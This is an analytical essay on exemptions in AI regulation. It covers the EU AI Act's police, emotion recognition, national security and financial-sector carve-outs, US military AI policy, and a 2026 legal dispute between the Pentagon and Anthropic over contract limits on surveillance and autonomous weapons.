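Lawmakers can have the same problem even though they aren't deciding a dispute. *The Trouble with Cases* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2010) extends the argument to any policy made in response to a few striking cases. Members of Parliament voting on an amendment about missing children are in much the same position as Schauer's judge. They may be worse off, because the people who want the exception chose the example. Campaigners for police use wouldn't start with a man who has been wanted for three years for drug trafficking, although the exception for suspects can cover him.

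Sherwin (2006) found Schauer's points about bias very persuasive but thought his overall verdict on judge-made law might be too severe. The bias is a reason to check an example rather than ignore it.

One real edge case is enough to refute the claim that a use is never justified, or at least to make people who still want a ban openly accept what would be lost. Amnesty's position is consistent, but it means forgoing live identification even in a search where it would have found the child. Lawmakers can also use an edge case to decide what to put in the exception. The kidnapped child is a strong case because police are looking for a particular person, time is short and a court can review the request. Lawmakers can make each of those features a condition, and someone who relies on the child's case has little ground to object.

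An edge case can't show how often such cases occur, or how many ordinary uses would slip through an exception written for them.

### An illustrative calculation

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how those two unknowns matter. Suppose that a share *q* of all uses are edge cases, and that the rule does harm *C* in each of them. In every other use the rule does good *B*. An exception rescues all the edge cases, but a share *L* of the ordinary uses slips through it as well. On average, the exception saves *qC* per use and loses *L*(1 − *q*)*B*. It is worth having if:

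*qC* > *L*(1 − *q*)*B*

Suppose 1% of uses are edge cases, and the rule does 50 units of harm in each edge case (*C* = 50) and 2 units of good in each ordinary use (*B* = 2). The harm in an edge case is then 25 times the good in an ordinary use.

| Ordinary uses that slip through (*L*) | Harm avoided per use | Good lost per use | Is the exception worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.20 | Yes |
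| 40% | 0.50 | 0.79 | No |
| 100%, because the whole sector is exempt | 0.50 | 1.98 | No, by a wide margin |

The edge case is equally rare and harmful in every row. The exception breaks even when it also exempts about 25% of ordinary uses, so its value depends on how well lawmakers draft it and how strictly courts and regulators apply it. The last row exempts everyone, as many sectors request. This loses nearly four times as much as it saves, even though the example behind the request is real.

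Stricter conditions will also exclude some real emergencies. Suppose that a court procedure cuts the leakage *L* from 10% to 5% but blocks a fifth of the genuine edge cases. The net gain is about 0.30 per use with or without the procedure, so with these numbers, halving the leakage only makes up for the blocked emergencies. Police who complain that paperwork leads to deaths may therefore be right about a particular safeguard even if they are wrong about the ban.

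Supporters of a wide exemption can win the argument by raising *C*. If the harm in each edge case were 200, exempting the whole sector would be narrowly justified (2.00 against 1.98). Extreme examples, such as terrorism and dead children, matter for this reason. But *C* includes only the harm that the rule itself causes, so it excludes children whom the police would have found anyway and those whom the cameras would have missed. If live identification makes the difference in one search out of ten, the average harm from banning it is a tenth of the harm from losing the child. Police forces that want an exception should therefore be able to say how often the technology has found someone whom other methods did not.

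The Act will produce some evidence about *L*, because the yearly figures must include how many requests the courts decided and how they decided them. If courts refuse many requests, police are trying to use the exceptions too widely and the safeguard is working. A refusal rate near zero would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that police ask only in clear cases or judges approve whatever they receive. Figures for each exception would help, because the child's case supports only the first exception. A search for a wanted trafficker is usually part of an ordinary investigation, and the Parliament's alternative of searching recorded footage would often work nearly as well.

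### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

Lawmakers wrote a much looser exception to the ban on emotion recognition, AI that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as their faces or voices. In 2021 the Commission proposed little more than a duty to tell people it was being used. The Parliament's 2023 position banned it in policing, border control, workplaces and education, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. The final Act bans it only in workplaces and education, and allows it even there "for medical or safety reasons".

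A system that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep, the obvious edge case, doesn't need the exception. The Act's preamble doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, and it specifically mentions systems that detect tiredness in professional drivers and pilots. The exception matters for less familiar cases, such as software that detects when a trainee diver is starting to panic. With any edge case, lawmakers should check whether the rule already allows the use that people fear it forbids.

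The exception depends on the system's intended purpose, as does the exclusion of fraud detection from the Act's high-risk entry on credit scoring. It has none of the safeguards that apply to the police, such as prior court approval, proof of an emergency and a yearly count. A call centre could install software that tracks its employees' moods and say that it is protecting them from stress. Eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary of the Commission's 2025 guidance, describes the exception as narrow. That should exclude the call centre, but a worker or regulator would first have to find out about the software and object.

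There are reasons for the difference. Employers can't arrest anyone, and a judge could hardly approve every safety device in every factory. Emotion recognition that escapes the ban is also still a high-risk system, so the duties on testing and human oversight apply. But employers have a commercial reason to want the information for other purposes, so the share of ordinary uses that escape the ban could easily be larger than it is for the police. Lawmakers could reduce that share with little added burden by requiring employers to name the accident or illness the system is meant to prevent and to delete the data once it has served that purpose. The diving school could comply quickly, but the call centre would find it harder to explain why its managers needed the records.

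## Why is defence left out of general AI law?

Under the AI Act, police need approval from a court or independent authority to use live facial recognition. But none of the Act, including its bans, applies to armed forces or intelligence services. For example, an intelligence service that scrapes photographs from the internet to build a face recognition database may be breaking other laws, but it isn't breaking the AI Act if its purpose really is national security.

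### What "exclusively" means

Because the exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on purpose, the same software can be outside the Act for one customer and inside it for another. The preamble deals with such mixed cases in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. For software that picks out people and vehicles in drone footage, it gives these results:

| What happens | Is it inside the Act? | Who has to comply? |
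|---|---|---|
| The maker sells it only to armies | No | Nobody |
| The maker sells it to armies and police forces | Yes, though the armies' own use stays outside | The maker |
| An army lends its military version to a rescue service to look for flood victims | Yes, for the rescue work | The rescue service |
| An army buys a civilian version and uses it to find targets | Not the army's use | The maker, for its civilian sales |

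Software inside the Act still goes through the usual sorting by risk, and much of it owes few duties.

The word "exclusively" therefore restricts companies that sell AI more than the armed forces that use it. A company that wants to keep a product outside the Act has to give up selling it to police and civilian customers. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies would find this profitable, because security agencies often depend on industry and useful AI typically starts with commercial providers. That seems right for translation or image analysis, but less convincing for targeting software, which has no civilian buyers.

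The Act doesn't define military, defence or national security purposes, so it is unclear whether software that ranks applicants to join an army has a military purpose. Its exclusion for these purposes mentions AI systems but not AI models, while the exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) mentions both. A developer that sells a large language model in the EU therefore seems to keep its duties as a model provider even if defence ministries are among its customers.

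### From military use to national security

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of that year, drafted the justification that defence policy is subject to public international law, which is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force (quoted in European Center for Not-for-Profit Law [ECNL], 2022). The final preamble uses almost the same words.

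The Council's common position of December 2022 widened the Commission's exclusion to all activities concerning military, defence or national security, whoever carried them out, and dropped the word "exclusively". Parliament's 2023 position kept the Commission's narrow version. The final text included the national security exclusion and the phrase "regardless of the type of entity", as the governments wanted, but it restored "exclusively".

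Drawing on internal records of the governments' talks, Investigate Europe, a consortium of journalists, reported in 2025 that France had led the push for the wide version of the exclusion. The governments were already in dispute with the EU's Court of Justice. In a 2020 case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the Court ruled that a country cannot escape EU law by citing national security when it makes private companies do the work, such as storing their customers' phone records. Only national security activity that the state carries out entirely by itself is outside EU law. In 2021, the governments tried to overturn this distinction in a draft privacy regulation, and Vogiatzoglou points out that the AI Act uses nearly the same wording as that draft.

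She argues that the provision may conflict with the Court's reading of the Treaty, so a future ruling could narrow the provision. That is uncertain, because the Court was deciding how far existing privacy law reached, and the Treaty doesn't oblige the EU to use all the power it has. But the ruling makes it hard to claim that the Treaty forced lawmakers to write such a wide exclusion.

### Missiles and phone records

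Supporters of the exclusion cite the EU's limited powers, the law of war, secrecy and military need. These reasons are persuasive for weapons such as missiles. But national security also includes a security service searching its own citizens' phone records, and critics object that governments could use the exclusion to avoid the Act's safeguards at home.

The EU has limited power over defence because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member country. This limit covers domestic surveillance as well as missiles, and it explains why the EU can't tell a security service whom to watch. It explains less well why the company that sells the service its software should have no duty to test it, since the EU already regulates business close to the military. A 2009 directive governs how defence ministries buy weapons, and another EU law controls exports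 of goods with both civilian and military uses.

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Many states are also bound by treaty to check whether each new weapon is lawful before they use it. These rules suit weapons better than the AI Act would, because the Act's product safety procedures are meant to show that a product doesn't endanger health and safety, and weapons are designed to cause harm. But humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, so it doesn't cover a security service reading its own citizens' messages in peacetime.

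The preamble largely supports this, since it cites international law only for military and defence purposes. For national security it relies on the Treaty, the "operational needs" of the work and each country's own rules. The protection of someone under surveillance therefore depends heavily on where they live. However, the European Convention on Human Rights applies everywhere in the EU and has no general exclusion for national security. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU data protection law also still applies if the data came from a private company. She cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent for governments using national security to avoid EU oversight.

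Secrecy justifies limiting who inspects a system, as it does for the police. An inspector with a security clearance could safely read a list of the objects that a targeting program fails to recognise. Lawmakers could also have required a non-public register like the one for police systems. Inspectors are needed even more for domestic surveillance, because the people being watched usually don't know about it and can't complain.

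Military need is most convincing as a reason for exemption from particular duties. Like a car's emergency brake, a system that shoots down incoming missiles acts too fast for a person to overrule it, and a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed can't get permission from an operator. Software that searches phone records usually has neither problem. Military need therefore justifies exempting some weapons from some duties, but the Act's exemption is much broader.

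The exclusion would be easier to defend if national security had a clear boundary. The Court describes threats to national security as serious and present or foreseeable, and threats to public security, which the police ordinarily handle, as general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone could apply this distinction when a company puts software on the market. The same program may help an intelligence officer follow a bomb plot and later help the police watch a protest movement.

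### What governs military AI instead

In the United States, the main rule is *Directive 3000.09*, an internal policy of the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The current version, from January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this doesn't mean a person must control the weapon or approve each shot. For example, a commander could study an area, decide that any armoured vehicles there belong to the enemy, and launch a drone that then chooses among them. The primer adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although some news reports have said it does.

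The directive also has safeguards. According to the primer, the department must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and operators must be able to understand the controls. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the department can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

If the equivalence test that the EU now applies to product laws also applied to defence, the directive would do fairly well on testing but badly on independence, because the same department writes the rule, judges whether a weapon complies and uses the weapon. The directive also covers weapons but not surveillance. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that its scope is too narrow even for war, because software that combines sensor data and selects targets should now count as a weapon system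 itself.

The department can also change the directive without a vote in Congress. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary which staff were responsible for limiting civilian harm from autonomous weapons. Congress itself has mostly asked for information. The department must tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days and report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

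The White House budget office's April 2025 rules, which require federal agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI, also exempt AI in national security systems. A federal statute defines these as systems for purposes such as intelligence, code-breaking, weapons and commanding forces. Routine administrative systems for payroll or personnel management don't count merely because they support a military mission. This makes the American text clearer than the AI Act about software that ranks army recruits, which looks like personnel management.

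International law adds little that is specific to AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international law, including human rights law. That condition only restates obligations countries already had. Vogiatzoglou finds the national security exemption hard to justify, given that the Council of Europe's own human rights convention covers national security.

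Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In 2019, they agreed on non-binding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. In December 2024, the General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. The Geneva group's mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a 2026 review conference.

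### Anthropic's two limits

With so little law, a supplier's contract terms can matter a lot. In 2026, the Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic fought over two such terms. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military customers were looser than the commercial ones and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't directly see how the defence department used the model. In July 2025, with the limits in place, the department gave Anthropic an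 agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or to use a wartime production law to make it provide Claude without the limits.

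Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The department's strongest argument was that an elected government should decide how it fights, because it answers to voters and a software company doesn't. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, objected that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. The department also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding. Officials feared that the company might one day disable its software.

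Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular military operations and accepted that the department made military decisions. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were in some ways close. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department didn't want AI weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. But Anthropic's two contract terms would still have restricted the department, because "human involvement" can mean merely that someone decided to launch the weapon, and the law on surveillance has gaps. American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine millions of such records into a picture of individual lives. An "all lawful uses" clause allows whatever falls in these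 gaps, which Anthropic's terms did not allow.

The practical effect of the limits is harder to judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no publicly known use of the most advanced AI models in autonomous weapons as of April. The limits may therefore not have stopped any weapon the department was about to use, but they did force it to say openly that it wanted no limits beyond those in law.

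### What the courts decided

The two designations went to different courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Lin struck down the designation made under a procurement statute. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment.

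On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic couldn't switch off a model it had delivered, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department would need new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

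The judges in both cases had to decide how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms. They did not decide whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance with AI should be legal. Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, so it could simply have stopped buying Claude.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, suppliers' terms will be a much weaker safeguard than they seemed in 2025. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United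 States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A contract limit also has weaknesses that don't depend on the courts. It binds only one supplier, the public may never see it, and the supplier can drop it under commercial pressure. A statute would bind the department whichever model it bought. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in 2026 a Senate panel approved a bill that would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of how they chose targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House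 draft that would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission-planning software.

Meanwhile the department is expanding its use of such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for creating a command for autonomous warfare, two months after Hegseth proposed it. The bills concern weapons and targeting, so even if Congress passed them, they would not include Anthropic's other limit, on mass surveillance of Americans.

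## Are banks and insurers already regulated enough?

Banks and insurers argued that an AI law would add little except paperwork because the EU already regulates them closely. Lawmakers accepted part of this argument. The AI Act applies to some of the decisions that matter most to customers, but it lets financial firms meet several of its duties by following banking or insurance law.

### Which financial AI is high-risk

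Annex III of the Act, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists two financial uses. One is evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores. The other is assessing risks and setting prices for people who buy life or health insurance. Neither entry covers software that scores only companies or software that prices car insurance.

The European Commission has published examples from either side of the line:

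| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| A score that helps a bank decide on a mortgage | An estimate of what the mortgaged house would sell for |
| A credit agency's score that others use to decide on access to housing or phone service | A decision to lend someone money against shares they already own |
| A review of an application for life insurance | A check on whether a health insurance claim is valid |
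| A premium for a group of health insurance customers | A warning that an existing borrower may default, for the bank's internal risk control |

The Commission reasons that checking a claim is neither risk assessment nor pricing, which is a fair reading of the text. But a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation is usually worse off than someone who pays a slightly inflated premium.

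Companies that build high-risk AI systems for credit or for life or health insurance assess them without a notified body. However, Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires banks and insurers to assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Most private companies don't have this duty, usually including employers that rank job applicants with AI.

Finance also kept its own regulators. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority that already supervises a financial firm also enforces the AI Act against it if the AI system is directly connected with the firm's financial services. This rule therefore doesn't cover a bank's software for sorting job applications. A country may choose a different authority, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 74.7*, and national supervisors of eurozone banks should send the European Central Bank (ECB) anything relevant.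 The Act's preamble lets supervisors include the AI checks in their ordinary inspections.

### How insurance came in and small lenders lost their exemption

The Commission's 2021 proposal included credit scoring but not insurance. It also exempted small providers that built a scoring system for their own use. That November, Slovenia, as chair of the Council, added insurance in broad terms that covered premiums, the decision to insure someone, and claims.

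Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, objected that existing law already dealt with the risks. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, also preferred to leave the details to insurance legislation. BEUC, the European consumer federation, wanted insurance on the AI Act's high-risk list. By December 2022, EU governments had narrowed the insurance entry to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, which excluded claims assessment.

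Parliament's 2023 position removed the exemption for small lenders and added one for fraud detection. The final Act combined Parliament's fraud exemption with the governments' wording on insurance.

Some of the pressure to narrow the credit entry came from a supervisor, the ECB. In its 2021 opinion on the proposal, it suggested leaving out simple statistical methods that people supervise and that have only a minor effect on the assessment. Its examples included logistic regression, a decades-old technique that weights each fact about an applicant, such as income or missed payments, and adds up the results.

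Lawmakers didn't adopt that exemption, but the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI seem to place some uses of logistic regression outside the Act. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* warns that the scope remains uncertain where banks combine statistical techniques with automated inference, so firms make cautious assumptions. If the narrow reading of the definition prevails, a bank could avoid the Act's duties by keeping an old scoring method, even if that method treats applicants less fairly than a newer one.

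### The fraud exception

The entry on credit scoring excludes AI "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The preamble's exception for fraud detection is narrower, covering only systems "provided for by Union law", but the preamble also excludes models that calculate how much capital banks and insurers must hold.

There is a reasonable case for the fraud detection exception. A program that looks for forged payslips does a different job from one that predicts whether an applicant can repay, and customers benefit if it catches thieves quickly. But a false alarm can block an honest person's wages or end a loan application. The software's workings need to be hidden from criminals, but that doesn't justify failing to test how often it accuses the wrong people.

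The Commission treats fraud detection more strictly in public benefits than in banking. It classifies software that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefit as high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop the payment. A bank's flag can delay a loan in much the same way. Unlike benefit claimants, loan applicants can apply elsewhere, though this helps less if banks share their suspicions.

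In July 2025, the Electronic Money Association, a trade body for payment companies, asked the European Commission to extend the exemption to anti-money-laundering checks and broader fraud compliance systems. In its *EMA response to European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems* (2025), it argued that these also have a legitimate purpose of preventing risk, so the Act should treat them consistently.

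That reason would also apply to credit scoring, which prevents risk by protecting the lender from bad loans. A better argument for the association would have been that money laundering checks need no exemption because they don't measure creditworthiness.

The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines come close to that argument. According to Mondaq's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, anti-money-laundering systems ordinarily fall outside Annex III, unless their purpose is linked to credit scoring and they are meant to do both at once. A system that scores credit falls outside Annex III only if its main purpose is detecting fraud. This should stop a lender from relabelling its credit model as a fraud tool, though the provider writes the description of the system's purpose. The law firm William Fry points out that insurance pricing has no fraud exception, so a pricing system that also looks for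 fraud is still high-risk.

The association also asked whether systems that comply with EU data protection law and include meaningful human involvement could avoid the high-risk class through Article 6(3), the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. Credit scoring systems almost certainly could not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and profiling includes automated predictions about someone's finances.

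### What the European Banking Authority compared

In 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks and coordinates national supervisors, examined how far existing banking and payments law already covers the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, concentrating on credit scoring. It published a factsheet on 21 November. The main finding, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*, was that there were no significant contradictions between the two sets of rules. The EBA also saw no immediate need to issue new guidelines.

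Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* gives examples from the EBA's letter to the Commission. The AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to monitor them, keep logs and report incidents. The EBA found that these duties complement several existing ones:

- The Capital Requirements Directive makes banks identify, manage and report their risks.
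- The Capital Requirements Regulation and the Payment Services Directive make them keep records.
- The Digital Operational Resilience Act makes them report major computer failures.

Finding no contradictions between banking rules and the AI Act doesn't show that the banking rules provide equivalent protection. Hogan Lovells notes that compliance with banking supervision doesn't automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. The EBA also compared what the laws require, not how well banks obey them, and it wrote many of the detailed banking rules itself.

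The AI Act already has its own list of shortcuts for financial firms:

| Duty | What the Act allows a bank to do |
|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | Rely on banking governance rules, except for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting |
| Monitoring a system in use (Article 26) | Rely on banking governance rules |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Combine it with the bank's existing process, without leaving anything out |
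| Documents and logs (Articles 18, 19 and 26) | Keep them with the records banking law requires |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Report only breaches of fundamental rights law, if the bank has equivalent reporting duties elsewhere |
| Data quality (Article 10) | No shortcut |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | No shortcut |
| Accuracy and cybersecurity (Article 15) | No shortcut |

Banking compliance counts as compliance with the AI Act only in the first two rows. The next two mostly avoid duplicate paperwork. A software company that sells a scoring model to a bank gets none of the banking shortcuts, because it isn't a financial institution.

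Banks gained little from the 2026 amendments beyond more time. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission's new power to lift duties under the equivalence test applies only to the product laws in Section A, so it doesn't cover banking law. The Commission must publish guidelines on how the Act fits with sector laws by 1 August 2027, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. That deadline leaves banks four months before the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

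Banks have no shortcut for cybersecurity, so they have to duplicate some work. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to manage computer risks and test their defences, which covers much of what the AI rules require. But ordinary security tests may miss some of AI's weaknesses. For example, someone could corrupt the data that trains a credit model, or work out which harmless-looking answers raise a score.

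Human oversight is a closer case. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, lets applicants ask for a person to review a credit assessment that used automated processing. Under the AI Act, the bank must have someone competent to oversee the system whether or not an applicant suspects a mistake and asks for a review, and the provider must design the system so that this person can overrule it. A bank that already has trained staff reviewing doubtful refusals would have to change little.

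The AI Act also helps smaller firms by putting duties directly on the companies that sell them AI systems, including the duty to inform users under Article 13. Banking law mostly doesn't do this. A bank supervisor can tell a bank to understand the software it buys, but that doesn't force the seller to explain it. The Electronic Money Association complained that large technology companies are often unwilling to share the documents its members need to comply. Part of the industry therefore has a reason to want the general rule.

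### Monitoring a credit model under both laws

Monitoring shows what a shortcut can miss. In an invented example, a bank buys a credit model and 1,000 people apply for loans. The model accepts 700 and predicts that 3% of them will default. A year later, 21 have defaulted, as predicted, and a lender would be pleased with that result.

The bank has no comparable data on the 300 people it refused. Even if 90 of them would have repaid, and most of those 90 were women, the default figures would be the same. The bank would need extra work to find this out, such as comparing refusal rates for men and women with similar finances, checking how refused applicants repaid other lenders, or lending to a small random sample of people the model rejects and accepting some losses.

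Under banking law, a bank monitors its lending model as part of managing its own risks. Refusing loans to women who would repay them doesn't threaten its solvency, so a supervisor concerned with the bank's financial safety has little reason to object.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires an ordinary company to monitor a high-risk system using the maker's instructions. If the instructions call for comparing refusals by sex, the company must do so. The Act treats a bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank follows the governance rules that apply to it, even if those rules don't call for the comparison. Banks must still use the system according to the instructions, which may close some of the gap if the instructions are specific. A bank that builds its own model also has a provider's duty to monitor it after release, and may make this part of its existing procedures only if they protect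 people equally well.

The shortcut is sound where the bank and its applicants want the same thing, such as a model that still works after a recession, but weak where their interests differ.

### Banks' record on data

The duty to use suitable data under Article 10 includes checking the data for biases. Banks have long-standing rules about data. In the 2008 financial crisis, many banks couldn't quickly add up what a failing company owed them. Afterwards, international supervisors on the Basel Committee wrote principles for collecting and reporting risk data.

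Banks have complied poorly with those principles. The ECB, which directly supervises the eurozone's largest banks, reviewed 25 of them and reported in 2018 that their progress was unsatisfactory. In 2023, a decade after publishing the principles, the Basel Committee found that only two of the world's 31 most important banks fully complied. In May 2024 the ECB was still setting out its expectations in a new guide.

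This evidence bears only indirectly on AI. The principles cover totals, such as a bank's exposure to one borrower, and a bank can calculate these badly while keeping accurate records of loan applications. A model trained on accurate records can also be biased, if loan officers turned down creditworthy women for years and the model learned from their decisions. But the evidence weakens the claim that having a rule is enough. Linklaters reports that the ECB will keep monitoring banks' use of AI, with a focus on governance and risk management.

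### What replaced the American guidance on models

The United States, like Britain, leaves AI in finance mainly to existing financial rules. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the most important federal document on bank models for the next 15 years. The agencies told banks to list their models, have people independent of the developers challenge them, and compare predictions with results. Although SR 11-7 was guidance, it shaped how banks managed models and how examiners judged them.

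On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps many of the principles but has less force. Failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

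The definition of model risk also became narrower. SR 11-7 defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models, while the 2026 version refers to "adverse financial consequences". A refused applicant's loss doesn't obviously count unless it costs the bank money. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

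The industry had asked for smaller changes. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* called for "tactical, common-sense enhancements" instead of an overhaul, and said the principles in existing guidance on models and outside suppliers should apply to banks' adoption of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* observes that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about agentic AI for themselves.

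The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's new name for it. The framework covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The OCC suggests judging an AI system by the consequences of failure and the degree of human oversight, not by how advanced it is. For example, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

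This is a sensible approach, but the OCC's framework creates no duties. Banks aren't even expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

Supervisors have been more active than these documents suggest. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that American regulators were questioning banks about AI, including fast-moving systems such as Anthropic's Mythos model. In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published their own guide for examiners, with questions to ask and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to act on AI in finance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress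 that AI threatens the financial system*).

### Reasons for refusing credit

American law is stronger on explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The rule applies to all lenders, not only banks, and has no exception for complicated models, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022.

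To find the reasons, a lender typically measures how much each factor, such as high debt or a short credit history, lowered the applicant's score. This is easy if the model adds up points. With a more complex model, the results can depend on the method of measurement, so the reasons may be only approximate.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation for more kinds of decision than the American rule covers, but only if they ask. For credit, the American rule is therefore at least as protective, and American lenders can fairly say that a general AI law wouldn't need to repeat it.

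But the reasons given to one applicant can't reveal a pattern across thousands. A woman may learn that her income was too low without learning that the model accepted men with the same income. Federal supervisors used to look for such patterns under the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make a practice unlawful if it disadvantages a group without good reason, even if nobody intended it to. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to move away from that doctrine, and in July the OCC told its examiners to stop checking for it.

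### Insurers and credit unions

American states regulate insurance. In December 2023 the national association of state insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states had issued it by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing their AI, test for errors and unfair discrimination, and check their suppliers. Regulators may ask for the records. The bulletin covers the whole business, including claims and fraud detection, so it is broader than the EU's entry on pricing. But it mainly explains how existing state laws on unfair practices apply, and an insurer's obligations depend on those laws and how well the state enforces them.

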